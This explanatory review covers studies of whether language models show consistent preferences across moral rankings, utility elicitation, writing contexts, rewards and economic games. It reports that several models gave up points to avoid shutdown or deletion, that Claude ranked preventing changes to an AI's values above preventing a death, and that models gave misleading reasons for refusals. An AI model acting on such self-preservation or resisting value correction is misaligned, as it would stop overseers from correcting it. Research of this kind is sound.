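- **General random utility model:** The model may have many rankings and draw a different one for each judgment. The probability that it judges x worse than y must equal the total probability of the rankings that put x above y.

A set of probabilities can satisfy the first definition but not the last. Suppose a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, but is split evenly between x and z. The single ranking x, y, z, from worst to best, fits because the model never contradicts it more than half the time. But no mixture of rankings fits, because every ranking in it would have to place x as worse than y and y as worse than z. Every ranking would then also place x as worse than z, so the model would always judge x worse than z.

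| Model | Sets that fit the weak utility model | Sets that fit the high certainty model | Sets that fit the random utility model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

The 36 of 60 sets that fit a single ranking support an optimistic reading. There are 2,097,152 ways to decide 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them (0.24%) are transitive. A model that decided each pair at random would almost never produce a ranking, so 36 sets is far more than chance would explain. GPT-5.2 failed in only one block, where its judgments formed a cycle in both presentation orders. The cycle involved cases that many people would also struggle to rank: a staff member who interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman that she looks like her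 overweight bulldog, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product.

One reason for skepticism is that the results usually changed with the order of presentation. For each model and block, the researchers compared the results when a scene came first in its pair with the results when it came second. In 26 of 30 cases, either the ranking or the violations of transitivity changed. In two of the other four, the model made the same violation in both orders. Only the remaining two, both from GPT-5.2, produced the same complete ranking in both orders.

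The count of 26 includes both small and large changes. In the three blocks where GPT-5.2's results changed, one or two pairs of neighboring principles swapped places. Most of DeepSeek's changes were also fairly small. The other three models' rankings sometimes almost reversed. In one of Llama's blocks, sanctity violations ranked as the worst in one order and the least bad in the other, and 20 of the 21 pairwise judgments flipped. Gemini and Grok each had a block with just as many flips. A flipped judgment means the model picked the same position both times, regardless of which scene was there.

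A preference for a position can even create a ranking. Suppose the prompts list the values in a fixed order, with fairness before liberty, liberty before loyalty, and so on. A model that always answers "1" would then produce a perfectly transitive ranking without considering the scenes, and reversing the order would reverse the ranking. This simple bias is unlikely to explain all 36 sets, because GPT-5.2's ranking often stayed almost the same when the order changed. But a transitive set is good evidence of a moral ranking only if the ranking also holds when the order changes.

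Position also affected the portfolio choices in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, so a fair comparison of monetary and moral choices would need to handle position the same way in both.

Rankings also differed between blocks, but this isn't clearly a fault. A model could reasonably consider a serious betrayal worse than a minor unfairness and a serious unfairness worse than a minor betrayal. The scenes within a block also differed in severity, by up to about one point when people rated them on a five-point scale. In every block, people rated the violation of physical care as worse than the violation of loyalty. A model that put physical care above loyalty may therefore have been responding to how bad each act was rather than the principle it violated. These differences in severity affect what the rankings mean, but not whether they are transitive.

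### How averaging creates a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before looking for a pattern. For each model and each pair of principles, Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities from the six blocks and two orders, then repeated the transitivity tests on the averages.

Four of the five models satisfied both the weak utility model and the random utility model, and all four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings. In an earlier study that showed people the same kind of scenes, most participants also ranked physical care violations worst and loyalty violations least bad. From the averages alone, a reader might conclude that these four models, each from a different company, had learned the same human-like moral hierarchy.

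Gemini did not satisfy the random utility model in any of its 12 separate sets, but its averages did. To see how this can happen, suppose a model compares three violations, x, y and z, in two separate sets.

| | Chance of judging x worse than y | Chance of judging y worse than z | Chance of judging x worse than z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
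| Average | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

In the first set, the model usually judges x worse than y, y worse than z, and z worse than x, which is a cycle. In the second set, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. No ranking or mixture of rankings can explain either set. But the averages of the two sets give the ranking x, y, z and satisfy the random utility model. The two cycles mostly cancel out, leaving each pair close to an even split with a slight lean.

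If two sets of probabilities each come from a mixture of rankings, their average does too, so it also passes the random utility model. Sets that fail can also average to one that passes, which makes the random utility model a poor test of averaged data. Under the weak utility model, averaging can turn passes into failures as well as failures into passes. For example, two sets that pass with different rankings can average to a cycle, which fails. No language model's averages satisfied the high certainty model.

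Wasson and colleagues write that the average rankings matched none of the separate sets. Their detailed results support this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, so the averages gave a false impression of those three models. But GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders.

Averaging over the two orders is sometimes useful because it removes the effect of position, and the remainder may be the model's response to the content. The average could help predict how often a model will condemn violations of physical care over hundreds of cases. But it can't show what the model will say when a hospital or a court presents one case, once and in one order, because that answer includes any effect of the order.

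The same problem complicates the most obvious comparison between choices about money and moral choices. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), members of the same research group, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. The models chose between gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 or an 8 in 24 chance of winning $4.75. Only 11 of 600 tests showed substantial evidence against transitivity, seven of them from a single model. In the moral study, 24 of the 60 sets failed the weak utility model and 47 failed the random utility model.

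The difference can't be attributed to the subject alone. Song and colleagues combined each model's answers from both presentation orders before testing them, so a model that reversed its judgments with the order could still have passed. They also counted a failure only when the statistical evidence against transitivity was substantial, so inconclusive results did not count as failures. The gamble test was easier to pass by chance, because about 12% of the possible patterns of choice among five gambles are transitive, compared with 0.24% among seven moral principles. The two studies also had no models in common. The results are compatible with models being more consistent about gambles than about morality, but also with there being no difference.

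### When the number of options changes

In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) examined another feature that shouldn't matter much, the number of options. They used 1,079 dilemmas, each with six actions that appealed to care, fairness, liberty, authority, sanctity or loyalty. In one dilemma, a manager discovers a software security flaw that could expose users' data. The caring action is to inform the users immediately and help them, and the loyal action is to work on the flaw with colleagues first.

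Each of nine models faced the dilemmas in four formats. It had to accept or reject a single action, or choose from two, three or all six. The researchers randomized the order of the options, so position shouldn't have favored any one principle. The table compares the accept-or-reject and six-action formats for two of the models.

| The action appeals to | GPT-4o accepts it on its own | GPT-4o chooses it from six | Llama 3 70B accepts it on its own | Llama 3 70B chooses it from six |
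|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 91% | 29% | 93% | 31% |
| Fairness | 68% | 33% | 70% | 17% |
| Liberty | 77% | 18% | 85% | 7% |
| Authority | 76% | 9% | 70% | 37% |
| Sanctity | 83% | 7% | 83% | 3% |
| Loyalty | 44% | 4% | 51% | 6% |

GPT-4o accepted actions based on sanctity more often than actions based on fairness, but chose fairness almost five times as often as sanctity when it had all six options. Llama 3 70B chose authority most often from the six, even though it accepted four of the other five kinds of action at least as often as those based on authority. Jotautaitė and colleagues conclude that the models' moral preferences are not robust, with GPT-4o the most consistent model and Llama 3 70B the least.

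This comparison alone doesn't prove inconsistency, because accepting an action is different from thinking it the best one. In the software dilemma, the action based on sanctity is to stop all other projects and bring the product up to the highest security standards. A manager could sensibly approve of this but prefer to warn the users first, and could do both. If the action based on sanctity were usually a good second choice, a consistent model would often accept it but rarely choose it.

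The results for two and three options are harder to explain. When GPT-4o chose between a caring action and a loyal one, it picked the loyal one 13% of the time. Adding an action based on authority raised the loyal action's share to 24%, and adding one based on liberty instead raised it to 27%. If GPT-4o had a fixed ranking of the actions in each dilemma, the loyal action would win among three only in dilemmas where it also beat the caring action head to head, so its share couldn't exceed 13%. A mixture of rankings would face the same limit. With all six options, the loyal action's share fell to 4%.

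The three-option format may have caused this. The shares in that format were all fairly close to a third, as they would be if the models answered more randomly there than in the other formats. Even so, anyone predicting GPT-4o's choices among three options from its answers to paired options would have been badly wrong. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also found that adding a third option distorted choices about money.

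GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas, so its lead in consistency may come partly from familiarity with its own writing. It also graded their quality, and one of the researchers checked 10% of them by hand, agreeing with its grades in over 92% of cases. Some principles were harder to represent than others. Care was properly represented in 1,068 dilemmas but sanctity in only 803, which may have made sanctity look less attractive than it would have with better examples.

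Jotautaitė and colleagues expect models to become more morally coherent over time. GPT-5.2's results in the 2026 transitivity study fit this prediction, but the four models that did worse were also recent. To confirm a trend, someone would have to give successive versions of the same model an identical test, varying the order and number of options each time.

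## The same preferences inside writing tasks and as rewards for work

Beyond choices about money, the best evidence that language models choose consistently comes from utility elicitation, in which researchers ask a model for many pairwise choices between outcomes and fit a numerical ranking to the answers. The outcomes include moral ones, such as saving lives in different countries, and one ranking usually fits the answers well. The ranking predicts the model's behavior in other settings less reliably. Parts of it change when the same choice comes up during a writing task, and models don't seem to work harder for a reward they rank highly.

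### Fitting one ranking to hundreds of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the outcomes, then recorded the percentage of answers that chose each outcome.

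To turn the percentages into a ranking, they used a Thurstonian model. It assumes that each outcome has an average utility μ, and that random noise with variance σ² raises or lowers this utility each time the outcome comes up. The outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins. The chance that x beats y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a gap of 0 into a 50% chance and a gap of 1 into an 84% chance.

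Suppose the noise is the same for every outcome and the square root equals 1. If a model picks x over y 84% of the time and y over z 84% of the time, the utility gap is 1 for each pair. The gap between x and z must then be 2, so the model should pick x over z about 98% of the time. If it picks x only 60% of the time, no set of utilities fits all three percentages. A good fit across hundreds of outcomes is therefore evidence of a single underlying ranking.

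The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. Cycles were rare partly because the outcomes varied so widely. Even a model that only roughly separates good from bad will rank a kayak above an asteroid strike. The moral scenes that Wasson and colleagues used were much closer in severity, which makes cycles more likely.

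The order of the options affected these choices too. When two outcomes were close in value, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed there, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick one. They support this by showing that utilities predict held-out choices better when the two orders are averaged before fitting. The explanation is plausible, but order can still decide a close choice if the model makes it only once, as it can in choices between portfolios.

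The study is best known for its exchange rates. For outcomes that involve a quantity, such as N lives saved in a given country, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

and calculated which quantities of two goods have equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such figures depend heavily on how much the model cares about quantity. If two countries have the same a, the model is indifferent when the ratio of lives is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. With a = 1, a ratio of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3. With a = 0.2, a difference of 0.46 is enough. A model that barely distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred can therefore have an extreme exchange rate because of a fairly mild preference between countries.

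Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions, introduced typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions after long logs of software-engineering work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these variations. But the logs had nothing to do with the choices, so the result doesn't show what happens when a choice is part of the work.

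They also asked open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the rankings apply beyond forced choices between "A" and "B", although even these models often named something else.

### The same choices in an article, an essay or a vlog

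In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made the choice part of a writing task. In the first line of the prompt, they told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. They then gave it the two options and told it to reason within that task before choosing. A neutral version had no task. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models in two experiments.

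In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and two were factual (which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy). For each model, the researchers tested whether the results for each trait differed between each pair of deployment contexts, which made 60 tests. About three would show a significant difference by chance, but the number that did ranged from 15 for Llama-3.1-8B to 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

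Rewording the question had much less effect than changing the context. On Llama-3.3-70B, 22 of the 60 comparisons between contexts showed a significant difference (37%), compared with 3 of 30 between paraphrases (10%) and 8 of 150 between temperatures (5%).

Taste explains only part of this, because Claude's answers to the two factual questions differed in 14 of 20 comparisons, a higher rate than for its answers about taste. But the factual differences may have been small, since the average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries (the study's "Global North" and "Global South") moved by 0.4 places across the models on the factual questions, compared with 1.9 on the others.

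The second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes about human lives, money, animals, AI agency, world events and the model itself. The overall order was mostly the same across contexts. The rankings from any two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and 21.9% of all comparisons of an outcome's rank between two contexts showed a significant difference.

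Rankings of world events were the most stable, probably because the list includes extremes such as nuclear war. Rankings of animals and human lives changed more. Claude's preferences about money also changed, with 51% of its comparisons for money outcomes differing significantly, compared with 38% for human lives. When Claude was writing a Reddit post, it ranked outcomes in which it owed money higher. So a model's preferences about money may not carry over from one writing task to another.

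| Model | Country comparisons that differed | Outcome comparisons that differed | Average change in an outcome's rank | Median change in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 60 | 12.0% | 2.7 places | 1.69 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 60 | 17.4% | 1.5 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 of 60 | 29.4% | 3.0 | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 17.6% | 2.9 | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 33.0% | 2.6 | 3.68 |

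Trhlik and colleagues describe Claude as the most context-sensitive model and Llama-3.1-8B as the least. Greater capability didn't remove the effect, but the evidence is mixed on whether it made the effect worse. Llama's outcomes moved about as far as Claude's on average (2.7 places against 2.6). Far fewer of Llama's changes were significant, which suggests that its choices were noisier and that real shifts were harder to detect. However, Llama's exchange rates did move less than Claude's.

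### What an exchange rate that moves by 2.47 means

The last column gives the change for the median pair of outcomes, which averages a factor of 2.47 over the five models. In each context, the researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of the other. They then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. Because this compares the extremes of five contexts, the figure is larger than the typical change between two contexts, which was a factor of 1.55.

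The ratios also depend on where zero is. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 3 and outcome B a utility of 1, a ratio of 3. If a new context makes "no change" more attractive by 0.5, A falls to 2.5 and B to 0.5, so the ratio rises to 5 even though the model prefers A to B as strongly as before. Ratios can become very large this way when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which helps explain why the exchange rate changed by a factor of 22 or more for about a tenth of the pairs.

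These are also ratios of utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates are ratios of quantities. The two are the same only if saving twice as many lives is worth twice as much to the model, and under the logarithmic curve it isn't. A factor of 2.47 therefore doesn't mean that the same trade would take 2.47 times as many lives in one context as in another. The same caution applies to the typical change that Trhlik and colleagues found when they measured human lives against a payment of $1 million, which was a factor of 1.84.

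Changes in rank don't have these problems, and some are important. In the school essay, for six of the seven world regions in the study, Claude ranked preventing modification of an AI system's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other contexts, so checking only the neutral version would have missed this.

Whether a model should give the same answer in every context is a separate question. A vlog script is in the first person, so a model that writes one may be predicting what its user would say, and a school essay calls for what a teacher would accept. Trhlik and colleagues did not test whether the model's own preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wants. In either case, the model could still be consistent within each context, like Echenique's shopper with two selves. But exchange rates measured in a survey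 would then be unreliable in another task, and a trading partner might profit from the difference.

### Giving up points to avoid shutdown

Models give up nothing when they answer a survey. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested choices in which they had to give up a point or two to act on a preference. The researchers told eight models to pick 1, 2 or 3 in a game, to earn that many points, and to aim for the most points. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also had an unwelcome consequence for the model, such as less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. The severity ran from 0 (no consequence) to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers asked each question 50 times at each level of severity.

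A model that gives up a point to avoid a consequence at severity level 4 should also do so at level 7. Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models on six versions of the game, and in 23 of the 48 combinations the model's choices changed significantly with severity. They classified only five of the 48 as coherent trade-offs, 17 as weak trade-offs and 26 as no trade-off. They conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

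As with the portfolios, models with equally orderly choices could have different preferences. Among the five coherent cases, Claude 4.1 Opus gave up the point to avoid any deletion risk above level 0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted risks up to level 4 but not higher ones.

The count of five probably understates how consistent the models were. Many of the 26 combinations without a trade-off came from models whose choices hardly varied with severity. Claude 4.1 Opus, for example, gave the same pattern of answers at every level of shutdown. A model that always takes three points fails the researchers' test for trade-offs even though its preference for points, which the prompt told it to have, is perfectly consistent.

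The test for a coherent rather than weak trade-off is also strict, since a model's choices had to move in one direction at every step from 0 to 10. The share of GPT-4o's usual choice varied by 90 percentage points across the levels of capability restriction, but the trade-off counted as weak because the share didn't move in one direction at every step. With 50 answers at each level, a few chance differences can produce a reversal. Other reversals may be real contradictions, and the classification doesn't distinguish them from chance reversals.

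A model might avoid shutdown only to keep scoring in later rounds. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by telling the model that the current round was the last, which should remove that motive. The resulting choices did not fit a purely strategic explanation, but the test used only ten answers at each level.

### A preferred outcome as the prize for good work

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether preferences affect effort. The researchers first asked seven models to make pairwise choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. In the first three categories, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a named country. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They also rose almost perfectly with the number saved, so the models were taking quantity into account.

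Each model then entered a writing competition with an essay, a grant proposal abstract, a technical incident report, or an English translation of a Chinese passage. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the judges chose the model's entry as the best. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes. They judged each pair in both orders, and the majority decided.

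The entry with the preferred prize won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). No model showed a reliable effect on any of the four tasks. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie and don't count towards these figures.

This result would mean little if the judges couldn't recognize better work or the models couldn't produce it. The researchers therefore made several other comparisons with the same tasks and kind of judging.

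| First version | Second version | First version's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as prize | Less preferred outcome as prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome as prize | Funding for a children's hospital as prize | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Appeal for maximum effort | No appeal, same prize | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled", same prize | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
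| Harmful outcome as prize | No prize mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The 76.8% for a plain appeal for more effort shows that the models could do better and that the judges noticed when they did. Even at the top of its confidence interval, the result for the preferred prize is only 3.6 points above an even split, compared with 26.8 points for the appeal. A small incentive effect is still possible, but not one as large as the appeal's.

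The appeal for effort easily improved on the children's hospital version of the prompt, so the models had room to do better, yet a preferred prize didn't help. This is evidence against the explanation that models always try as hard as they can, which would leave no room for a prize to improve their work. A weaker version is still possible, in which a model applies the same ordinary standard to every request unless the request itself asks for more. No prize would then matter, however much the model preferred it.

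The appeal for effort made incident reports about 66 words longer on average and essays about 17 words longer, with more unusual vocabulary, and the judges tended to favor longer entries. The models may have treated the appeal as just an instruction about how to write. The result still shows that the judging works, but it doesn't show that anything could motivate these models the way a prize motivates a person.

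Another possibility is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, just as a person might not believe the same message from a stranger. The harmful prizes are some evidence against this, because they made the work worse, so the models did not simply ignore the sentence about the prize. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and a model can reasonably avoid a harmful project even if it doubts that the project exists. None of the comparisons measures belief directly.

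The researchers checked some simpler explanations for the result. A larger gap in utility between the two prizes did not reliably produce a larger effect, so the problem probably wasn't just that the preferred prizes were too weak. Letting the models reason before writing essays also made no difference. Cost kept the researchers from testing the most capable models available, so the result may not apply to those models.

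### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Preferences do show up in some behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models from two unnamed companies. They asked each model to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time, and turned the choices into scores with the Elo system used to rate chess players. For 36 of the recipients, they also asked the models for a complete ranking, which closely matched the scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

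In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice closely followed their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to distribute, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. This is good evidence that preferences measured in one conversation can predict advice in another. However, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and the second prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

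The refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer about each pair. All five models refused more often when the pair included recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. This doesn't prove that the preference caused the refusals, because a controversial organization might both rank low and make a model cautious.

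A user might not be able to tell any of this from the refusal. Three of the models almost always called the choice a personal decision when they refused to discuss the recipients they liked best. For the recipients they liked least, they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time and appealed to neutrality more often.

The effects on the quality of work were small and mixed. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and each correct answer supposedly helped the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred. One tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, but this was significant only on the smaller of two question sets. Two showed no reliable effect. Even in a model with a clear effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred.

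Slama and colleagues found no significant difference for any model on longer tasks that required web searches, programming or breaking into practice computer systems. However, they had only 53 web-search tasks and 16 hacking challenges, and compared just the five most and five least preferred recipients, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on the reading questions. The writing competition could also have missed a small effect, so its results are compatible with these.

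Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons why preferences would affect advice more than accuracy. Training a model to be helpful may push it to do good work whoever benefits, and this could outweigh its preferences. If so, the preferences might reappear when the task is ambiguous or the training is weaker. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text, strong enough for the model to rank charities but not to act as goals. Repeating the tests on versions of a model with different amounts of helpfulness training would help distinguish between these explanations.

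## Resource use by agents: games, procurement and running a business

Language models' preferences can change a lot between one-off questions and games in which they manage money over several rounds. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, three models answered economists' standard questions as if a partner's money mattered about as much as their own. When the same models played games for similar payoffs, they gave almost no weight to the partner's money. Preferences are harder to infer when an agent buys supplies or runs a business, because poor planning or being given the wrong target can also lead to bad results.

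### One utility function for questions and games

The three models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, mid-sized open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each answered 15 sets of questions, ten adapted from earlier research and five new. Some were budget tasks, such as dividing tokens between the model and a passive recipient along 50 budget lines. In others, the model could keep tokens or give them up to support an environmental organization or retire EU emission permits.

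Each model also played three games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner. In every round, both players received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. A contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but also pays the other player, and the two returns together come to more than one token.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, the number is also a contribution. If the two contributions together fall short of a threshold, both players may lose some or all of the tokens they kept.
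- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is the effort a player puts into harvesting a shared stock. Crowding lowers the return on effort, and the stock collapses if the players take too much.

The prompt stated the partner's rule, for example that the partner would copy the model's previous choice, so the model didn't have to infer it. The players' choices also changed an environmental score, which the prompt reported separately from the tokens.

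The researchers fitted the same utility function to the questions and the games:

U = (1/10) { θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E }.

Here X is the model's money, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental outcome. θₘ is the weight on money, and θₐ is the share of that weight given to the partner's money. θ_eq measures dislike of a gap between the two players, and θ_env is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of θₘ, θ_eq and θ_env add up to 1.

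Suppose that in the public goods game, each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the model and 0.8 to the partner, so the model loses 0.4 tokens and the partner gains 0.8. If the model cares only about money and values both players' money equally (θₐ = 0.5), each contribution is worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 tokens to it, so it should contribute all ten. More generally, a model that cares only about money should contribute all ten tokens if θₐ is above 1/3 and none if it is below.

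A model that contributes little may be selfish, but it may also plan badly or choose partly at random. The researchers therefore estimated preferences and errors together. In their main formula for error, the probability of an action a is proportional to

e^(βQ(a)),

where Q(a) is the utility the model can expect after a, and β is its precision. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β rises, the model picks the best action more and more reliably. In the example with θₐ = 0.5, contributing all ten tokens has a utility 0.2 higher than contributing none. If these were the only two options and β were 10, the model would contribute everything 88% of the time.

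The researchers also allowed for occasional random choices, a tendency to repeat the last choice, less weight on later rounds, and planning only one round ahead. For the questions, which have no later rounds, they kept only imprecision and random choices. These additions improved the predictions. A version that assumed perfect planning and almost no errors predicted new choices in the games less well.

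### Generous answers and selfish play

In the main comparison, the models had no instructions about what to value. On the questions, all three weighted their own money and their partner's about equally. In every game, the weight on the partner's money (θₐ) was close to zero. The weight on the environment was high in the questions and much lower in the games. It was close to zero for all three models in the common-pool game, and for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. The weight on inequality was near zero in both the questions and the games, so the main change was a shift towards the model's own money.

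The researchers then used the preferences from the questions to predict choices in the last round of each game, where planning can't matter because no rounds follow. The models still earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept much more than predicted and left the partner with much less. Trouble with planning over several rounds therefore can't fully explain the models' choices.

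This tests shared preferences and prediction, and the models did badly on both. It does not test internal consistency. The researchers didn't calculate GARP violations or a CCEI, though they could have done so from the 50 budget lines.

Some play that looked generous was also consistent with selfishness. Suppose that in the collective-risk dilemma a player has 10 tokens, the partner contributes 6 towards a threshold of 10, and falling short means a 50% chance of losing everything. A player who contributes the missing 4 tokens keeps 6 for certain, while one who contributes nothing keeps 5 on average. Even a selfish player who maximizes expected earnings should therefore contribute 4. If the chance of loss falls to 30%, contributing nothing leaves 7 on average, so the same player should keep all 10 tokens. Judged on the first case alone, this player could seem public-spirited.

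The questions and games also differed in ways that could explain part of the gap. The partner in the games earned money through its own choices, unlike the passive recipient in the questions, so a chooser might reasonably be less generous to the partner. The environmental outcomes in the questions were tokens for an environmental cause or the retirement of real emission permits. In the games, they were abstract units with no physical meaning, so a model could care about the environment without caring about them.

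The two settings also require different arithmetic. A question typically lists what each party will get, while in a game the model has to work out the partner's earnings from a payoff rule. A model that worked out only its own earnings would look selfish, even in the last round. The researchers suggest varying the number of competing objectives separately from how the outcomes are presented, which would help test this.

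### What changes when the model has instructions

The researchers repeated the questions and games with 24 personas, each with a written set of priorities. The results suggest that the questions themselves lead models to give the environment more weight. Personas instructed to give the environment no weight still had an average estimated weight of 0.209 for it in the questions, compared with 0.029 in the games. Personas that cared only about money should have had a money weight of 1, but they averaged 0.626 in the questions and 0.984 in the games. A direct choice between tokens and a good cause may encourage charitable answers, so models becoming selfish when they play probably doesn't fully explain the gap in the main comparison.

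The common-pool game may not separate concern for the environment from self-interest well, because harvesting less can protect both the stock and the player's own earnings. A persona that cared only about the environment had an average environmental weight of just 0.423 in that game, compared with 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.879 in the public goods game. The near-zero weights that the models showed in the common-pool game without instructions are therefore less informative.

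Predictions from one game to another worked better than predictions from the questions. The researchers applied the preferences and error settings from one game to another without adjustment. These settings usually predicted the model's actual choice at least as often as a perfect planner that knew the persona's intended priorities. The exceptions were Qwen's choices in the common-pool game and one of the predictions for Muse. Data from the collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions of the other two games.

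The personas range from complete selfishness to complete altruism, which makes this test easier than it sounds. Behavior in one game will usually reveal the kind of persona, and that alone helps to predict behavior in the next game. Predicting how models without personas will differ from each other is harder. The researchers also transferred the error settings, so stable preferences alone don't explain the success. The result applies to short games that were each described in only one way and played with a known, scripted partner.

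### Learning what to buy

A real purchasing agent often has to find out which products are good. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested this in a simulated procurement task. The agent has a fixed budget and a list of deals, such as $2 for two units of product A and three of product B. Each product has a hidden effectiveness score. Over 100 rounds, the agent submits purchase plans and learns how many workers each plan would support. The products come in k categories, and the number of workers is

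f = ∏ᵢ (Σⱼ eⱼzⱼ)^(1/k),

where eⱼ is a product's effectiveness and zⱼ is the quantity bought. The sum runs over the products in category i, and the product runs over the categories. Products in the same category can replace each other, but a plan that leaves any category empty supports nobody. The hardest version has 100 products in ten categories.

The researchers tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025, and the newer ones generally did better. On the hardest version, the average score rose 41 percentage points with each later year of release. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reached 99.6% of the highest possible number of workers. A low score on this task means the agent failed to find a good plan, but its aim may still have been stable throughout.

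Exploration can even look like inconsistency. An agent that wants to learn about a product has to buy some of it, sometimes before it knows whether the product is worth the money. If prices changed between rounds, the agent might buy mostly product 2 in a round when product 2 is expensive, and mostly product 1 in the next, when product 1 is expensive. Those could be the purchases in the two-budget example that has a CCEI of 0.8, although the agent wanted the same thing both times and was only gathering information.

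The procurement task uses the same budget and deals in every round, so the budget lines never cross and a GARP test can't detect inconsistent choices. To test consistency, researchers would have to change the prices after the agent had learned what the products do, then analyze only the purchases it makes after that.

Skill at one economic task doesn't guarantee skill at another. Fish and colleagues also had the agents assign workers to tasks without knowing either side's preferences, and set prices while demand shifted in a predictable pattern. OpenAI's o4-mini ranked third of the eight models on procurement, fifth on scheduling and sixth on pricing. The researchers attribute the difference to procurement requiring more calculation, which suits a reasoning model. A model could therefore spend money well in one task and badly in another without any change in its values.

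### Repeating the same trade-off

Fish and colleagues designed a second set of tests, which they call litmus tests, where two goals conflict and there is no single right answer. In one, the agent repeatedly assigns tasks to workers and has to balance efficiency against equality. Another tests patience about money, and a third tests whether agents that set prices compete or collude.

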